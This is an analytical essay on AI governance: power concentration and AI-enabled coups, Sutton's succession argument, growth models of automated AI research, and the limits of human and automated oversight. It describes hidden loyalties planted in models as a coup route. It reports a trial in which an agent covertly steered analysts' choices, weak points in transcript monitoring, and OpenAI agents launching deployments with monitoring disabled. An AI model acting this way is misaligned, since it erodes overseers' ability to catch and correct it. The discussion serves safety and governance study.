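In 2015, Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, tried to defend what was right in determinism, the idea that technology has a direction of its own. Many historians had dismissed the idea because, when they studied inventions closely, they found people arguing, guessing and changing their minds. Dafoe argued that both sides could be right at different scales. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared the dispute to one about waves. Someone who studies wind and someone who throws stones into the water can both explain ripples. A third person notices that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. She can't explain why, but the others would be wrong to dismiss the pattern.

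Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the mechanism. A group can adopt a new technology, ignore it or use it in an unusual way. But if another group uses it to gain wealth or strength, the first must eventually follow or risk losing its resources to the second. Selection works at several levels. A few people can build almost anything they like on a small scale, but a way of life needs resources to spread and must survive its neighbours to last. Usually nobody has to fight, because people anticipate the pressure and adapt to it.

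One of his examples, taken from the historian Thomas Hughes, is Britain's electricity system. Local power stations suited the country's preference for local democracy and lasted until around the Second World War, when they became too expensive and the country moved towards a national grid.

Japan's rulers restricted firearms and kept most foreigners out for some two centuries. The country stopped keeping up with foreign weapons, though Dafoe goes too far in saying that it lost the technology, since guns never disappeared from Japan. In 1853 the American commander Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within about 15 years a new government had taken power, and it set out to learn everything it could from the West. Japan's rulers had made a real choice to limit the technology, but they could keep to it only while stronger countries left Japan alone.

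How long a country can hold out without a technology depends on how much strength it gives up. Suppose two countries start with equal strength, one renounces a technology, and the other's strength then grows 1% a year faster. The second country will be twice as strong as the first after about 70 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.01). With a 10% advantage this will take about seven years, and with a 50% advantage less than two. If AI gives an unusually large advantage, the room for choice that Dafoe finds in history could shrink to a few years. The calculation assumes that the rival keeps pursuing the technology, which an agreement might prevent.

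Dafoe's limited determinism is better supported than the claim that people never had control, though it is hard to test, because any lasting choice can be explained as one that competition hasn't yet reached. It implies that efforts to change direction will probably last longer when they create little competitive disadvantage, or when they also change the competition. Seat belts are an example of the first kind, since somebody could have developed them before cars and had them ready. Choosing between two whole paths of development is harder. Someone would have to find two that both work, which companies are already trying to do because the knowledge is valuable, and then predict the consequences of each. Dafoe would pay particular attention to the start of large investments in infrastructure, before sunk costs make it hard to turn back.

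### Whose control

A government or company could satisfy most definitions of human control while giving nearly everyone else no say. Kasy thinks enthusiasts who expect AI to solve every problem and pessimists who expect it to destroy humanity both wrongly imagine a conflict between people and machines. He sees conflicts between people, for example between job applicants and an employer that uses AI to screen out likely union members.

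Individual rights offer the applicants limited protection. An applicant can refuse to share her own data, but the employer can still learn from other people's data what union members tend to have in common. Kasy therefore wants the people affected by AI systems to have a shared, democratic say in what those systems optimise.

At present the objectives belong to whoever can pay for the inputs, and the mathematics of prediction favours large organisations. Kasy cites a formula that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022:

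prediction error = A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28 + L₀

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and A and B are constants. L₀ is the error that would remain no matter how large the model was. Halving the first term takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 12 times as much data. The computing power needed for training grows roughly with the product of parameters and data, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much. Better methods reduce the computing power needed, but the largest companies can use those methods too.

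Automation could make this inequality more dangerous. Chan and colleagues point out that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while none can vastly out-think and outperform the others. For example, someone with secret access to a much better model could use it to persuade key officials. Kulveit and colleagues expect that replacing soldiers and officials with AI would weaken citizens' leverage. It would also leave fewer people able to refuse to take part in a coup.

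Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, examined this danger with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which describes three ways AI could help a small group take over. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to them, somebody could build a hidden loyalty into a model that looks neutral, or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking or strategic planning. In a segment of 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon*, Davidson discusses installing secret loyalties at a very early stage. If models build their successors, a loyalty installed early could spread as an accidental flaw could in the misalignment cycle, except that the AI would be doing what somebody wanted.

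### When central control weakens public control

Restricting advanced AI to a few licensed developers would make accidents easier to prevent, but would leave fewer organisations able to resist a developer that abused its power. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophic accident over some period, and a 5% chance of having leaders willing to seize power. Suppose also that an attempt succeeds only if the leaders of every developer take part, and that all these chances are independent.

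| Licensed developers | Chance of a catastrophic accident | Chance of a successful seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 10% | almost 0% |
| 10 | 18% | almost 0% |

A regulator concerned only with accidents would choose a single developer. In this example, which uses invented percentages, going from two developers to one halves the chance of an accident but makes a seizure of power 20 times as likely. That result depends heavily on the assumption that the two companies act independently. If one head of government could command both, the second company would offer little protection against a seizure of power.

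Security measures can involve the same trade-off. A company that keeps its training methods secret makes them harder to steal, but also makes it harder for outsiders to find a hidden loyalty.

Supporters of central control can reasonably reply that if many developers are racing, the public may not be able to control any of them, and that voters gain nothing from a wide distribution of power if one careless company causes a catastrophe. They can also point out that more than eight billion people can't jointly manage a training run, but the public only needs to be able to set limits, learn when somebody breaks them and remove the people responsible. A central authority can meet those conditions if courts, legislators and outside experts have enough access and power to restrain it.

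If the worry about concentration is right, measures to control AI should come with measures to constrain the people who control it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing access to advanced capabilities among several institutions. Regulators could also require developers to publish the objectives they train for, which would give affected people something specific to challenge. Kasy thinks people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and his argument doesn't depend on whether the public would choose wisely.

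### Accepting succession

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave his reasoning in four steps: humanity has no unified view of how to run the world; researchers will work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton concludes that succession, either to AI or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable.

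The first and last steps are the weakest. States can agree on a particular limit without sharing a view of how to run the world, as some have done with weapons. Intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, since the cleverest people rarely govern. A large enough difference in intelligence might eventually do so, but that leaves open when succession would happen, on what terms, and what would become of the people alive at the time.

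Even if succession is inevitable, it may not be welcome. Sutton suggests that people could regard AI systems as their offspring and take pride in them. The comparison has some force, since few parents want to control their children forever. But parents don't usually expect their children to take over a world that other people still live in, and they care what their children are like. A very intelligent system might have no experiences, or might pursue something that no person would recognise as worthwhile, so its intelligence alone would be a poor reason to give it control of the future. Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton for their work on reinforcement learning, signed Chan and colleagues' warning that losing control of AI is an extreme risk.

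Even someone who accepts Sutton's view has reason to want human control for now. Until succession happens, people have to decide what the successors will value and how to protect the humans who live alongside them. If developers lose control early, people may get successors that nobody, including Sutton, would have chosen.

### Control over another being

The philosopher Sven Nyholm raised a different objection in 2022, that the value of control depends on what a person controls. Writers on AI tend to treat more control as better, yet people condemn slavery even though they admire self-control. Nyholm argues that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it, even if only because of what that wish represents. Control over an AI system that works as an extension of its user could be closer to self-control, and therefore good.

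The argument is stronger if some AI systems are, or will become, beings whose interests matter. Nobody can yet settle whether that is true, but most people agree that complete control over a being with its own interests needs a very good justification. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited but considerable control over AI systems is desirable. People already accept similar control between humans. For example, a quarantine officer may confine a healthy-looking traveller who could be carrying a dangerous disease, but may not put him to work.

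A developer that took both philosophers seriously could keep the power to shut down or correct a system that might be dangerous, and give up control that is only convenient. It would also need a way to notice when a restriction was no longer needed, because a temporary precaution can easily become permanent when the controllers benefit from it.

Nyholm's argument applies much less to control over the course of AI development. Deciding not to build a kind of system doesn't dominate anyone, just as a couple who decide not to have a child don't wrong a child. If it would be wrong to control a being completely and dangerous not to, the best time to act is before anyone creates it. Governments could discourage developers from building systems that plausibly have interests of their own until people know how to live with them safely. This would require more control over AI companies, but it might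 reduce the number of such systems that people have to control.

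## How fast automated research can accelerate

Reviewers, auditors and legislators could probably keep up if automated research made AI progress a third faster, but they would have much more trouble if it made progress ten times faster and the pace kept rising. Economists have adapted a standard model of innovation to work out which speed-up is more likely, and in the autumn of 2026 measurements from inside Anthropic and OpenAI added more direct evidence.

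### The growth model

AI software here means everything that improves AI apart from the chips: algorithms, data, code and training methods. Let A be the level of that software, measured for example by how much work a given amount of computing power can do. The model gives the growth rate of A as

g = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

L is the amount of research labour and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

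Once AI agents do all the research, L grows in proportion to A, because an improvement that halves the computing power an agent needs lets the same chips run twice as many agents. The growth rate then becomes a constant times A^(λ − β). Each doubling of A multiplies this rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually compare the two using the ratio r = λ ÷ β, called the returns to research effort. The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper defines r in the same way, but writes E for labour.

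Suppose r is 1.5 and λ is 1, so β is two thirds. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26, so the next doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. The table compares this case with lower values of r, again with λ at 1.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings compared with the first | Length of the tenth doubling if the first takes six months |
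|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79% | 4.4 times | about 3 weeks |
| 1 | 100% | 10 times | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 135% | 53 times | about 7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. They take a little over two years if r is 1.5 and almost 27 years if r is 0.7, so the software can still improve enormously even when progress is slowing. But r can't stay above 1 forever, because there are physical limits to what a chip can do, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

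The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one set of tests, agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a possible tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that agents as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power than today's agents, and that a company would take all of that computing power away from its customers.

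### Estimates of r

If software and research labour have both grown at steady rates for some time, the extra labour must have been just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. r then equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour. For example, r is 2 if software doubled twice while the number of researchers doubled once.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three subfields of AI, using the number of people who had published papers in each as a proxy for research labour. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, the most relevant subfield and the only one whose 90% interval, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The interval is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third subfield. Ho and Whitfill consider the data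 and assumptions in this debate shakier than most people realise.

The true value of r could be lower than estimated because computing power grew rapidly over the same period. Some ideas, such as the transformer design behind current language models, give large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones otherwise. Historical estimates include these gains in the output of research, but research might have achieved less with a constant supply of chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out post-training, so they miss some of what researchers achieved. Counting authors can bias the result either way. If a neighbouring field contributed ideas and grew faster than the one Ho and Whitfill counted, their r is too high.

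Chan and colleagues use the averages from this work, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to project progress after full automation. Each doubling of A would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate for training efficiency, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and what now takes a year would take five weeks.

This projection also depends on λ. Its value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas in most versions of the model λ is at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the value of λ matters much less than whether r is above 1.

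### Hard-to-automate tasks

The basic model treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough mediocre researchers could replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do.

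Research cannot keep accelerating through gains in efficiency or capability alone. If only efficiency improves, agents finish their part ever faster and then wait for people to do the rest, as in the earlier calculation with Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed number of agents over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for the acceleration to continue.

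Tadepalli's central estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. It relies on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If the tasks in AI research vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. That figure may be too high. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the remaining human work would fall by about 65% in five months. By Chan and colleagues' figures, the share of Anthropic's research that AI did not lead fell by only about a quarter in the five months from March to August. The two measures differ, since a company may not delegate everything its models could do, but the gap is large.

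The estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Each year, efficiency on fixed tasks has improved by about 2.5 times and research staff at leading developers has grown by about 2.4 times. In Tadepalli's simulations, both values exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from past rather than current AI development.

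Much of the uncertainty comes from the efficiency figure. Efficiency that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles about every nine months, half as fast as Chan and colleagues assume. At that speed, their 17 months would become almost three years. They also cite a study in which the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, though cheaper hardware explains part of the fall.

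### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a software-driven explosion would have to happen before companies could build many more data centres. How much this shortage of computing power would slow research depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. A large workforce of agents might choose its experiments so well that it needs fewer of them, or it might produce far more promising ideas than it could test.

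Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how well labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however much labour there is. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got one estimate above 1 and one below.

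The first version of the estimate looks at how the companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to salaries. They bought far more computing power per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58 and leaves an intelligence explosion possible. The second version assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the leading models. Those models grew during the same years, so under this assumption the price of one experiment rose faster than salaries. The companies still shifted their spending towards experiments, which suggests that labour could not replace them. This version gives a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra labour would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

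The second result rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one per company per year. A news report said that OpenAI used a third as much computing power for research as for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run never changed, although the second version is about that number. The first result uses better data but doesn't account for the growing size of the models that researchers want to improve.

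Much therefore depends on whether small experiments predict what happens at large scale. Researchers can already forecast some properties of a large model from much smaller ones, but Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at increasingly large scales. Agents might get better at these forecasts, which would ease the bottleneck.

Software progress might speed up dramatically even if computing power is a real bottleneck. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power (σ) of about 0.83, at which unlimited AI labour would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)), which is about 30 for a σ of 0.83, 4 for two thirds and 2 for one half.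 A 30-fold speed-up would fit a year of progress into about 12 days, which would still worry anyone who had to supervise the research.

### Data and long training runs

Data is a less general constraint. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for models that surpass them. In mathematics and programming, developers already get around this with reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts. Much of AI research also produces quick, checkable results, which biology often doesn't, so AI could become superhuman at improving AI long before it becomes superhuman at medicine.

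Time could be harder to get around, since a large training run can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time from one improved system to the next the "generation time". The basic model leaves this out because it treats improvement as continuous. With r at 1.5, λ at 1 and a first doubling of six months, it gives infinitely many doublings within about 29 months. Ord proves that this can't happen if generation time has a minimum, however large each improvement is, because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period.

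In the same example, suppose each generation doubles A and can't take less than three months. The fourth doubling takes exactly three months, and the pace then levels off at twice its starting value. If the minimum is one month, the pace levels off at six times its starting value after about two years. Growth could still accelerate if each generation brought a larger improvement than the one before. People would then have the same amount of time between models but more changes to examine in each.

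Some loops are much shorter than a training run. Developers can improve an existing model repeatedly through post-training, or let an agent rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of gains quickly because they change only a small part of the system. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate at first, as automation shortened generation times, and then continue at a fast but steady rate until it approached some limit. He recommends that governments consider requiring developers to report their generation times.

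### METR's study of Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and why. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but this is very uncertain, and the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

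The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models the company had not released. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, that share would mean it would have reached only about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help.

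This is much less than employees believe. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers little weight. People answered quickly, and a programmer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. In a survey at OpenAI, researchers said what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, the agents add the equivalent of two thirds more staff.

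METR's own figure may also be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which AI improves fastest, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The comparison also depends on the index's scale, because a doubling in points per year need not mean a doubling on another reasonable scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in standard ratings but exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

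Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from resolving these doubts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He wrote on X that revealing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a "road map" for going faster, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

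Still, the result surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

A doubled pace does not show that r is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. METR ruled out a faster increase in training compute as the cause, but that does not show that Anthropic would have accelerated with a fixed supply of compute. Chan and colleagues, drawing on Cunningham and colleagues' work, think AI has not yet reached the self-sustaining threshold but is probably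 approaching it.

### OpenAI's results and the role of algorithms

OpenAI's figures show agents improving quickly but unevenly. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Infobae reports that the company acknowledges part of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

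Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch them, and 25% of those to write the code that serves models. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success on each were independent, agents would complete all three without help only about 7% of the time. A few difficult tasks can therefore keep people involved in most projects even after agents can do the rest well.

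OpenAI's overall progress seems to have accelerated less than Anthropic's. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, although the periods and models differ from those in METR's study.

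By another measure, progress accelerated steeply in 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports the error that the company's models make in predicting text they have not seen, which is the same kind of error that pre-training reduces. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so it does not reflect the large gains from post-training in that period. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may partly be a measurement artefact.

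Pachocki expects the largest effects of automation to come later, and perhaps suddenly. OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for over a year before an upgraded model began to solve one long-standing question after another. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research "as soon as 2027", because simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years. The growth model produces smooth curves, so it would not predict such a jump.

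In a software-driven explosion, automated research would speed up only the part of progress that comes from better software, not more chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that this part makes up half of recent progress, and Tadepalli uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons. Finding better algorithms may still require many experiments, so these shares don't show which of Whitfill and Wu's two results is right. They are more relevant to whether limits on training compute can slow AI development.

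### Evidence that would change the forecasts

Better data on efficiency would do the most to reduce uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. In Tadepalli's analysis, knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing everything else would remove only 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. If developers opened their records and these showed efficiency on fixed tasks growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, well below the growth of their research staff, people who expect an explosion should become much less confident. Growth by a factor of six a year should worry people who expect diminishing returns to keep progress slow.

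A developer could test the compute bottleneck by giving similar teams the same agents but different amounts of computing power for experiments. If a team with half as much fell far behind however many agents it ran, that would be strong evidence for a bottleneck. If it kept up by designing better experiments, the sceptics would lose one of their best arguments. The test would have to include large models, because that is where the two sides disagree about the value of small experiments.

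Comparing people with and without AI has become harder. In February 2026, METR reported that its trials of software developers no longer worked well because some participants avoided submitting tasks that AI would speed up greatly. They knew they might have to do those tasks without AI. The trials therefore missed some of the cases in which AI helps most.

Repeating METR's study at Anthropic could also shift opinion. If agents took over much more of the research and the pace stayed at about twice the old rate, the gain would look like a one-off benefit from better tools. If the pace doubled again without faster growth in computing power or staff, a feedback loop would be a more likely explanation. Critics such as Narayanan might still want agents to succeed at open-ended research, which they failed at in his tests.

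No such measurement could prove that acceleration will continue. Ord shows that a growth rate can rise for a while whether or not the process eventually explodes, so forecasters also need to know what might stop the acceleration. METR investigated this at Anthropic, but the company redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

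## Whether people can still check what automated research produces

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, is one of the main reasons to doubt that a person who approves an AI agent's work has checked it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes several experiments on this bias. The report is by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data.

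### When reviewers follow the machine

In one of these experiments, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. Experience may not always help. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 mammography readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

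Many decisions in research have no single right answer, unlike the reading of a mammogram. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such decisions in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the trial behind the 86% figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite. They asked 50 analysts to use Anthropic's coding agent to judge whether a fictional advice programme for farmers worked. The analysts made four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, and then recommended whether to expand the programme. Each choice of method was between two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly, and the analysts didn't know that it had been assigned a preference.

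Because of the coin flip, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched its preference half the time. The actual analysts matched it 86% of the time, as one would expect if the agent had settled 72% of the choices and the analysts had made the other 28% independently (72 + 28 ÷ 2 = 86).

Forming an opinion first gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already stated a preference changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

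The trial measured deference rather than automation bias, since neither option was wrong and a good argument is a reason to change one's mind. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* notes that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so everyday influence may be weaker. But the trial may also understate the problem, because coin flips determined which way the agents pushed each analyst. If a company's researchers all consulted copies of one model, they would all be pushed in the same direction.

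### Remedies that helped and remedies that didn't

Explanations can make people's decisions less accurate. In a 2021 experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple, easily understood explanation. AI agents are very good at writing such explanations.

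Accountability seems to help. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

A standard fixed in advance may also help. In Anthropic's trial, analysts could compare their results with a threshold for how much the programme needed to raise productivity. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't. This difference was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the agent's effect on the choices of method. But the agent had already influenced the methods that produced the analysts' results. Its preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

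Reviewers also respond to what their employer wants. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. According to EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer at an AI company may face similar pressure if managers are waiting to start the next training run.

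### A legal duty to oversee

Many laws require a person to oversee automated decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can then do harm. It lets a government adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes, and that person can be blamed when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show that the algorithm is appropriate and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could use the algorithm.

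EDPS describes a profiling algorithm that Poland used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much support they would get. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024):

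- The operator has a practical means of intervening and overriding the system.
- The operator has the information needed to understand and evaluate its decisions.
- The operator has agency, meaning real freedom to override a decision when appropriate. Someone who fears punishment for doing so lacks it.
- The operator has fitting intentions, meaning a commitment to reducing the risks. Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices, but they had targets for the number they issued.

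An AI developer could meet most of these conditions by giving reviewers enough time, authority and protection. The information condition is harder to meet. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine does it properly. She thought people could at most judge whether the machine's decisions seemed acceptable. Reviewers of automated research will increasingly be in this position if agents become better researchers than the reviewers are.

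Green's argument means that before legislators rely on a requirement for human approval in AI research, they should ask for evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. It doesn't show that such a requirement is always worse than none.

### Fifty transcripts a week

Developers already use AI for most of the reviewing. Infobae reports that Anthropic examined the oversight of more than 30,000 agents running at the same time on its internal platform. Its monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions as they happened. A second set reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags one or two in a thousand for possible problems.

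Pistillo and colleagues report that about 100,000 transcripts a week are flagged on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone. AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000. If one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, the platform produces 50 to 100 million a week, and people read between one in a million and one in two million of them.

Such a tiny share can be enough if the filter is good. Suppose 500 of 50 million transcripts contain a serious problem, and the 100,000 transcripts that the monitors flag include 450 of those 500. The table shows how many serious cases people would find by reading 50 transcripts a week.

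| How the 50 transcripts are chosen | Serious cases found |
|---|---|
| At random from all transcripts | one every 38 years or so |
| At random from the flagged ones | about one a month |
| By a second filter that ranks them perfectly | 50 a week |

People don't need to read all 500 cases, because one confirmed case can show them what to search for. But this approach depends almost entirely on the second filter. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps.

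To trust the filter, an outsider would need to know what it misses. Reading unflagged transcripts is a poor way to find out, because serious problems are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 contained a problem, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 and find nothing, which would take more than a century at 50 a week. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. If a company planted 300 flaws and caught them all, it could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of flaws of that kind.

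Planting known flaws in automated research would show how often human reviewers catch them. Airports already test screeners this way by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray displays. Apollo Research has planted failures to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Such a test could overestimate how many flaws reviewers normally catch, since people and AI systems may behave differently when they suspect a test. It would also reveal little about kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

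An outsider would also need to know how much of the agents' activity the filter covers and how long people take to respond. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A serious incident could produce far more flags than people can handle. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident with 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to read them, although a company would presumably assign more people.

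Monitoring is incomplete at OpenAI too. The company reports monitoring its frontier models in most but not all deployment settings. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

### More code, the same attention

Companies keep most of their code private, so Bodkin and colleagues looked for changes in human review at open-source AI projects. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period from late 2025 to June 2026. People still reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no sign of AI use. For accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools, the share fell below 30%.

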